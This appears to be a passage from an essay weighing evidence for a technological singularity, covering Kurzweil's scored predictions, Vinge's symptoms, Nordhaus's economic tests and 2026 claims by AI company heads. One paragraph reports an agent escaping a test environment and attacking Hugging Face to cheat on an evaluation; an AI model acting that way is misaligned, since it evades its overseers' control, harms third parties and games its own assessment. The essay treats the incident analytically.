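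More of the disagreement over Kurzweil's predictions comes from how to read them. He wrote that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because they carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. Most people would not call a phone in a pocket embedded in clothing. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found the predictions hard to score. Their loose wording lets whoever is scoring them choose the reading that suits them.

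Another problem with the raters' percentages is that they count related statements separately. In a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's account of the 2009 results, one rater discussed two statements about roads. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The rater marked the first false and the second true, so a failed prediction about roads counted as half right. In the 2019 list, all five statements that the raters unanimously called false were about realistic virtual presence or touch, so one mistake was counted five times.

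The 42 per cent figure also has no obvious benchmark. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, since many of the statements were quite specific, but nobody can say what a random prediction would look like. A comparison with other people's forecasts from 1999 would be fairer, but few people wrote down so many.

The fall from 42 to 24 per cent suggests that Kurzweil's forecasts were less accurate the further ahead he looked. Armstrong also suggested checking the 2019 list again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years early, and in 2039, in case things happen half as fast as he thought. Two of the predictions, that most lessons and most meetings would take place remotely, came true in much of the world in the spring of 2020, within months of the deadline. The technology had been ready for years, but people chose to meet in person until the COVID-19 pandemic prevented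 it.

A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil's forecasts about software had done much better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition and machine translation looked like failures for a long time, then began to work well just before 2019. This fits the record in the separate fields, where software has advanced faster than almost anything that has to be physically built or put into a body.

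### Where one field has sped up another

Protein structure is the best-documented case of convergence. In a contest held every two years, research groups predict the shapes of proteins from their amino-acid chains. Laboratories have already worked out these shapes but not yet published them. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold scored a median of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of an experiment. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories had determined about 190,000 shapes in half a century, and a single one could take years.

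Biology also helped AI here, because the program was trained on those laboratory structures. But the structures only helped it learn about proteins and did not make other AI programs more capable.

AlphaFold removed one slow step in drug development, but the later steps are still slow. The company Insilico Medicine used AI, though not mainly AlphaFold, to choose a target for a drug against a fatal lung disease and design the molecule, which it says took about eighteen months. The first two stages of human trials then took about three years, and a larger trial still had to follow. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from the start.

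Brain mapping depends on AI even more. FlyWire's software traced neurons through millions of images of the fly's brain, and people then spent about 33 years of combined work correcting its mistakes. Without the software, the job would have been impractical. The implant that gave the man in California his voice back also uses a neural network to interpret his brain signals and a language model to choose likely words.

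In all these cases the help came from computing. Roco and Bainbridge expected fields to assist one another in this way, and there is good evidence for that modest claim.

### The links that are missing

Kurzweil's forecast also needed brain scans to supply methods for AI, and this has largely not happened. Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and they didn't derive it from brain scans. Neuroscience did influence AI earlier. In the 1960s scientists recorded from single neurons in the visual system of cats, and their findings inspired a type of network later used to recognise images. But they made those recordings with electrodes, decades before the detailed scans that Kurzweil was counting on.

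Nanotechnology in Drexler's sense has contributed nothing to computing, since chip makers still print their circuits with light. Cheaper genome sequencing hasn't made computers faster either. The only clear feedback loop is within computing, where AI programs help engineers write code and design chips for the next AI programs.

In Kurzweil's timetable, the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology came a few years before strong AI, and models of the brain's regions supplied the AI's software. A defender of Kurzweil could say that the other links will appear once AI is strong enough to design nanomachines and interpret brains. That may happen, but it would reverse the order he forecast.

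## How would anyone know that it had begun?

Progress since the 1990s has been so uneven that anyone can find one recent event that seems to confirm the singularity and another that seems to refute it. A sign is better evidence if someone named it in advance. In 1993, Vinge named signs that would suggest a singularity was coming and others that would suggest it wasn't. The economist William Nordhaus later worked out how an approaching singularity should affect a country's economic statistics.

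### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work. By 1993 engineers had programs that drafted their designs and did their algebra. He thought the truly productive work would fall to an ever smaller elite, and that technology would finally cause the mass unemployment people had long predicted.

Machines have moved up roughly as he expected. Anthropic says its own models wrote about 80 per cent of its new code in May 2026. OpenAI says its model Astra solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026).

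There is much less sign of the unemployment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October 2026 that AI was already reducing employment in call centres and customer service, according to TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, but these are not high-level jobs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that some large employers were hiring again because AI had turned out to be costly and limited. American unemployment stayed below 5 per cent throughout 2025. A company can also automate many tasks without dismissing anyone if its staff spend more time on the rest, so unemployment may be a late sign.

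Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the general public. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might be losing his imagination with age. In AI the delay can now be shorter. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability for free four months later. But the Internet would make ideas spread faster even if no greater intelligence were coming.

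He predicted that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace as the event approached. It is now common enough that the heads of the largest AI companies discuss it in interviews. This is the weakest of his symptoms, because an idea can become commonplace without being true, as the idea of flying saucers did.

All these symptoms could also appear if software kept getting better at an ordinary pace. Their absence wouldn't prove much either. Vinge thought the final step would probably surprise even the researchers, who might believe they were "just tweaking some parameters".

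### Signs that it isn't coming

For Vinge, the main sign that the singularity was not coming would be hardware levelling off in the early 2000s because new chips had become too complicated to design. In that case, nothing would "wake up", and there would be no runaway growth in intelligence. People would probably see the period as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

Something like this happened to the clock speed of ordinary processors, the number of steps they take each second, which stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s at three to four billion. But the cause was heat, not the difficulty of design. Manufacturers got round it by making many processors work side by side, and computing power per dollar kept growing, though more slowly than Kurzweil had forecast.

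Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, describes the failure in more detail. He called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and its causes form a chain:

1. People still have to write software by hand, as a branch of engineering.
2. Projects that try to use more powerful hardware fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. A bug in a fully automatic air-traffic system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point at the same time.
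3. Customers stop asking for faster chips, because nobody can use them properly.
4. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails without having reached a physical limit.
5. Research on new materials stagnates too, partly because it no longer gets better computers.

In an earlier talk, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge expected memory and signal-processing chips, the simplest hardware, to keep improving after other chips had levelled off. People would have superb entertainment and enormous databases, but not the software to make good use of the data. He pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the singularity was.

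The first step in the failure Vinge described did not happen. Programs now write a large share of software, and they learned to do so from enormous collections of text and code, the sort of databases he thought would lie idle. Investors have put huge sums into hardware instead of losing interest in it. This is good evidence against that particular failure, but AI could still level off later, at some point above its present ability, and the 2040 date in Vinge's scenario has not yet arrived.

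He also sketched three long futures without a singularity. In one, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns and may destroy civilisation. In another, the population shrinks peacefully until everyone can live well. The third is a cycle of disasters and recoveries, which he found much more plausible than the peaceful future. As insurance, he recommended settlements beyond the Earth, which would first require much cheaper rockets. He also recommended research into extending human life, because people who might still be alive in 500 years would have a reason to plan that far ahead. But he still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

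### What it should do to the economy

A field can advance very quickly without much effect on the whole economy, because people also need food, housing and care. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, therefore asked how easily information could replace everything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which compares the change in what people buy with the change in relative prices.

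Suppose the price of computing halves relative to the price of labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, businesses use about 2.4 times as much computing per hour of labour, so their spending on computing rises by about 19 per cent relative to spending on labour. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and their relative spending falls by 29 per cent. As computing gets cheaper, its share of the economy therefore grows in the first case and shrinks in the second.

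Nordhaus applied this to consumers first. If they spent a growing share of their money on the goods that were improving fastest, overall growth would speed up towards the rate at which those goods were improving. In American figures for 89 kinds of spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest instead tended to take a slightly smaller share, which lowered growth by about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

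Businesses matter more, because they can use information to produce more information. In Nordhaus's model, computers and software produce output, and people invest part of it in more computers and software, which improve every year. If the elasticity is above 1, machines gradually replace labour until the economy consists almost entirely of machines making machines, and its growth rate rises without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, labour remains the bottleneck and growth per person eventually fades.

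In one simulation the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers stays the same and technology improves capital by 10 per cent a year. Growth becomes explosive after about seventy years. Wages also soar, but workers receive a shrinking share of total income. Nordhaus dates the singularity to when the economy grows by 20 per cent a year, which in the simulation happens when the owners of capital receive about 80 per cent of income.

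He derived six tests from this part of the model:

| What Nordhaus measured | What a singularity requires | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between labour and capital | Elasticity above 1 | About 1, so unclear |
| Productivity growth | Speeding up | Much slower since 1970: failed |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000: passed |
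| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Slowly falling: failed |
| Information's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising: passed |
| Productivity in industries outside information technology | Speeding up | No general rise: failed |

The last test addresses the objection that official statistics miss the benefits of the Internet and mobile phones. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics suggest, the industries that use them should have had unexplained productivity gains, and on the whole they didn't.

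Nordhaus then extended the two trends that had passed his tests. Capital's share of income would reach 80 per cent in about 2100, give or take twenty years, and information's share of capital would take more than a century to get that high. He concluded that the singularity was not near. A steep fall in the price of capital goods and faster growth in wages would also be signs, according to a summary in the forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?*, but neither had appeared.

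Recent figures change this picture only a little. American labour productivity grew by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s but close to the average since the Second World War. Hourly pay rose about 1 per cent faster than prices in 2025. Workers' share of business income fell to about 54 per cent in the third quarter of that year, the lowest since records began in 1947, leaving about 46 per cent for capital. If capital's share rose by half a percentage point a year, it would still take about seventy years to reach 80 per cent, so Nordhaus's date has hardly changed.

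Investment has changed most. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of American output in the first half of 2025 but about nine-tenths of its growth. This change is in the direction required by Nordhaus's fifth test. But the growth came from buying computers and software, some of them imported, and doesn't show that the computers had begun to produce much.

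### How much the economic tests can show

A weakness of the tests is that economists estimated the elasticity from decades in which computers could do only a small part of most people's work. If a program becomes able to do nearly everything an accountant does, replacing accountants with computing becomes much easier, and the old estimate no longer applies. Nordhaus partly recognised this, since he saw no reason why the elasticity should stay constant.

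His extrapolation is also odd for this purpose, because he extended slow trends in a straight line to date an event defined by trends speeding up. One participant in the forum thread objected that he had used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technology. Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, accepted that the data contradicted the model but noted that it was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity, and he asked readers for a simple one that fitted the facts better.

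If growth, productivity and capital's share of income all began to rise steeply together, it would be hard to deny that something extraordinary was happening. But the lack of such a rise wouldn't rule out a coming singularity, because under Hanson's theory of growth modes, the statistics could look ordinary until shortly before the change. The failed tests show that no singularity has reached the economy, but they are much weaker evidence about what might be happening inside a few AI laboratories.

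### Altman, Musk and Clark

Three people who run or helped to found leading AI companies say that the singularity has started. The first was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He did not define the singularity in the essay. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and he expected the rest to happen gradually, with each wonder soon becoming routine. He thought life in the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways.

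He also described progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Such a curve has no special starting point, so a writer in 1990 could have made the same remark with as much justification.

But Altman did give some conditions that people can check. He wrote that progress would be very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. The same would be true if robots could mine materials, run factories and build more robots. Neither has happened. He expected systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, and the year's mathematical results support him, as far as they have survived checking. He forecast that robots able to do tasks in the real world would arrive in 2027.

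Elon Musk, who runs xAI and Tesla, announced in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was its year (Electrek, 2026). He came closest to defining it on a podcast that month, where he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", in the version printed by LaPresse (2026). A few weeks later, AI agents began posting to one another on Moltbook, a new social network. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk described this as "just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that humanity used far less than a billionth of the Sun's power. By that measure, practically anything people do in the next thousand years would count as an early stage.

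If the comparison with an event horizon is accurate, people, including Altman and Musk, couldn't tell from events around them whether they had passed the point of no return. A black hole's horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can get out, while the singularity is at the centre. According to general relativity, someone who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special while crossing the horizon.

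Altman dropped the distinction in July 2026, when he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Musk cited posts about such advances when he repeated his own claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who replied that the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it, could not sustain itself, and stopped when OpenAI shut it down.

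The attack is evidence about control, which is separate from self-improvement. A mediocre program can escape from a badly built test environment, and one that was rapidly improving itself might do exactly what its owners asked. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been more cautious, speaking only of "the foothills of the singularity".

Clark made the most substantial case, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok in October 2026. He said the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun", according to Asianet Newsable (2026), and cited AI's rapid progress on hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology. He said better AI would help scientists make discoveries, which would improve technology and infrastructure and so make even better AI possible. He also imagined running hundreds or thousands of copies of himself.

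This is the argument for convergence with AI at its centre. But Clark said he expected science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years", so he was reporting a present cause and predicting its effect. TVN24 defines the singularity as the moment when AI begins to outpace people's ability to control it. By that definition Clark would have contradicted himself, because he told the same audience that AI was still under human control.

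### Forty-four trillion dollars

Clark told the finance officials in Bangkok that American output could reach about $44 trillion by 2030, compared with just under $31 trillion now. The number comes from a model by Anthropic's economists, who treat each job as a collection of tasks that AI might speed up, take over or leave alone. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes its three scenarios, all in 2025 prices:

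| Scenario | What AI does by 2030 | US output in 2030 | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Has about as much effect as the Internet did | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | Can do half of all knowledge work | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | Does nearly all knowledge work by itself | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% higher |

Anthropic does not present the extreme scenario as a prediction, and Clark agreed that the figure sounded far-fetched. The scenario assumes that AI systems can repeatedly improve themselves, that businesses adopt them very quickly and that almost no new knowledge work appears for people. It can't be evidence that self-improvement has begun, because it already assumes self-improvement.

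The extreme scenario is still useful as a test. To reach $44.4 trillion, the American economy would have to grow by an average of roughly 8 to 10 per cent a year until 2030, several times its recent rate. If it is still growing by 2 or 3 per cent in 2028, the scenario will already be almost out of reach. Growth in the scenario eventually rises to 15 per cent a year, still below the 20 per cent at which Nordhaus would say that a singularity had arrived.

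### Marcus's reply, and the money

Marcus published his reply in July 2026, before Clark's lecture. He complained that, as far as he knew, none of the company heads had defined the term, and he went through the usual definitions himself. In his view, there was no age of abundance, and people had not merged with computers and could still switch the machines off. On loss of control, he noted that a person at OpenAI had started the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, with the company's ordinary safeguards turned off. He saw no sign that the future had become impossible to foresee, and thought it laughable to claim that any machine had met Good's standard of surpassing every human at everything. He judged that current AI could manage at most two of the ten feats he had listed for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

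Marcus is right that definitions are missing, apart from Musk's vague one, and his list is a fair answer to anyone who says that the singularity is fully here. The list is a weaker answer to the claim that the singularity has begun, because abundance and a merger with machines are supposed to come at the end of the process. Kurzweil put the merger in 2045. A machine that surpasses everyone at everything may also come later, since Chalmers allows that a much less able system could set off the chain if it were good enough at improving itself. Marcus also doubts that later generations will call any single moment the singularity. If he is right, a checklist of finished results is a poor way to recognise the beginning.

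All three speakers had money at stake. Musk's podcast came out as xAI completed a $20 billion funding round, and Electrek connects his claims with falling sales at Tesla. It also notes that he had predicted human-level AI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public in November at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Altman's company sells the technology he was praising.

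People in this position have a reason to announce a singularity whether or not one has started, so the announcement alone is very weak evidence. But they also see new systems months before anyone else, and their interest doesn't make them wrong. Their actions may be more informative than their statements. Axios reported in August 2026 that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company that would automate research, beginning with research on its own AI. Giving up such a job is good evidence that Dean believes the project might work soon, though not that it will.

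### Accelerating change: has growth left its old range?

Kurzweil's singularity has no clear first day, because in his account technology has been accelerating all along. Evidence would have to come from many fields at once. Medicines would reach patients in months, the cost of building houses and power stations would keep halving, and output per person in the richest countries would grow at rates they have never sustained. Even growth well below Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent would be significant. Several years of 7 or 8 per cent growth in the United States, without a war or the recovery from a recession to explain them, would break with two centuries of history.

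Nothing like this has happened. AI and some research that depends on it have changed very fast, but most of what people buy has changed at an ordinary pace. Much of what is new in the figures so far reflects spending on AI, but only the results of that spending could show that Kurzweil's period had started.

### The prediction horizon: are forecasts failing sooner?

People have always failed to predict the distant future, so a few surprises would not show that the singularity had begun. Vinge's idea implies that people should become unable to predict as far ahead as they can now. Someone could test this each year by scoring forecasts made one, two and five years earlier. If the five-year forecasts became no better than guesses, and the two-year forecasts later did too, the range of useful prediction would be shrinking.

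The record so far doesn't look like that. Forecasters have made large errors about AI, but in recent comparisons company leaders' near-term predictions were mostly off by several months to a year. Clark's use of a model of American output in 2030 also suggests that he still thinks the next few years can be forecast, if only in rough scenarios.

Vinge's definition also requires the cause to be a mind greater than any human one. Musk said in July that AI was "already superhuman at many things", which is true, but superhuman ability at particular tasks is not enough, since even a pocket calculator has it at arithmetic. The system would have to surpass capable people across most kinds of intellectual work, including long projects where nobody has told it what to look for. No published test shows a system that does. In a 2005 talk, Vinge allowed that the start of a slow transition might be "a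 matter of debate". The present argument is consistent with such a start, but also with a fast-growing industry and no singularity.

### The intelligence explosion: does the loop keep itself going?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, without people having to keep adding researchers and chips. Axios describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution. This is too easy a test, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and nobody thinks the first chip-design program began an intelligence explosion.

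The clearest evidence would therefore come from a company that kept its staff and computing power constant for a year or two while its AI improved faster and faster. No company has tried this. They have all expanded as quickly as they could, so even when progress is very rapid, no one can tell how much of it the AI caused. Axios adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the data centres. The best available estimate, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, but the shortfall is smaller than the estimate's uncertainty.

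There is good evidence that AI helps improve AI, but none yet that the process could run away. If it did run away, outsiders might not find out for some time, because the companies publish little about how they use AI researchers.
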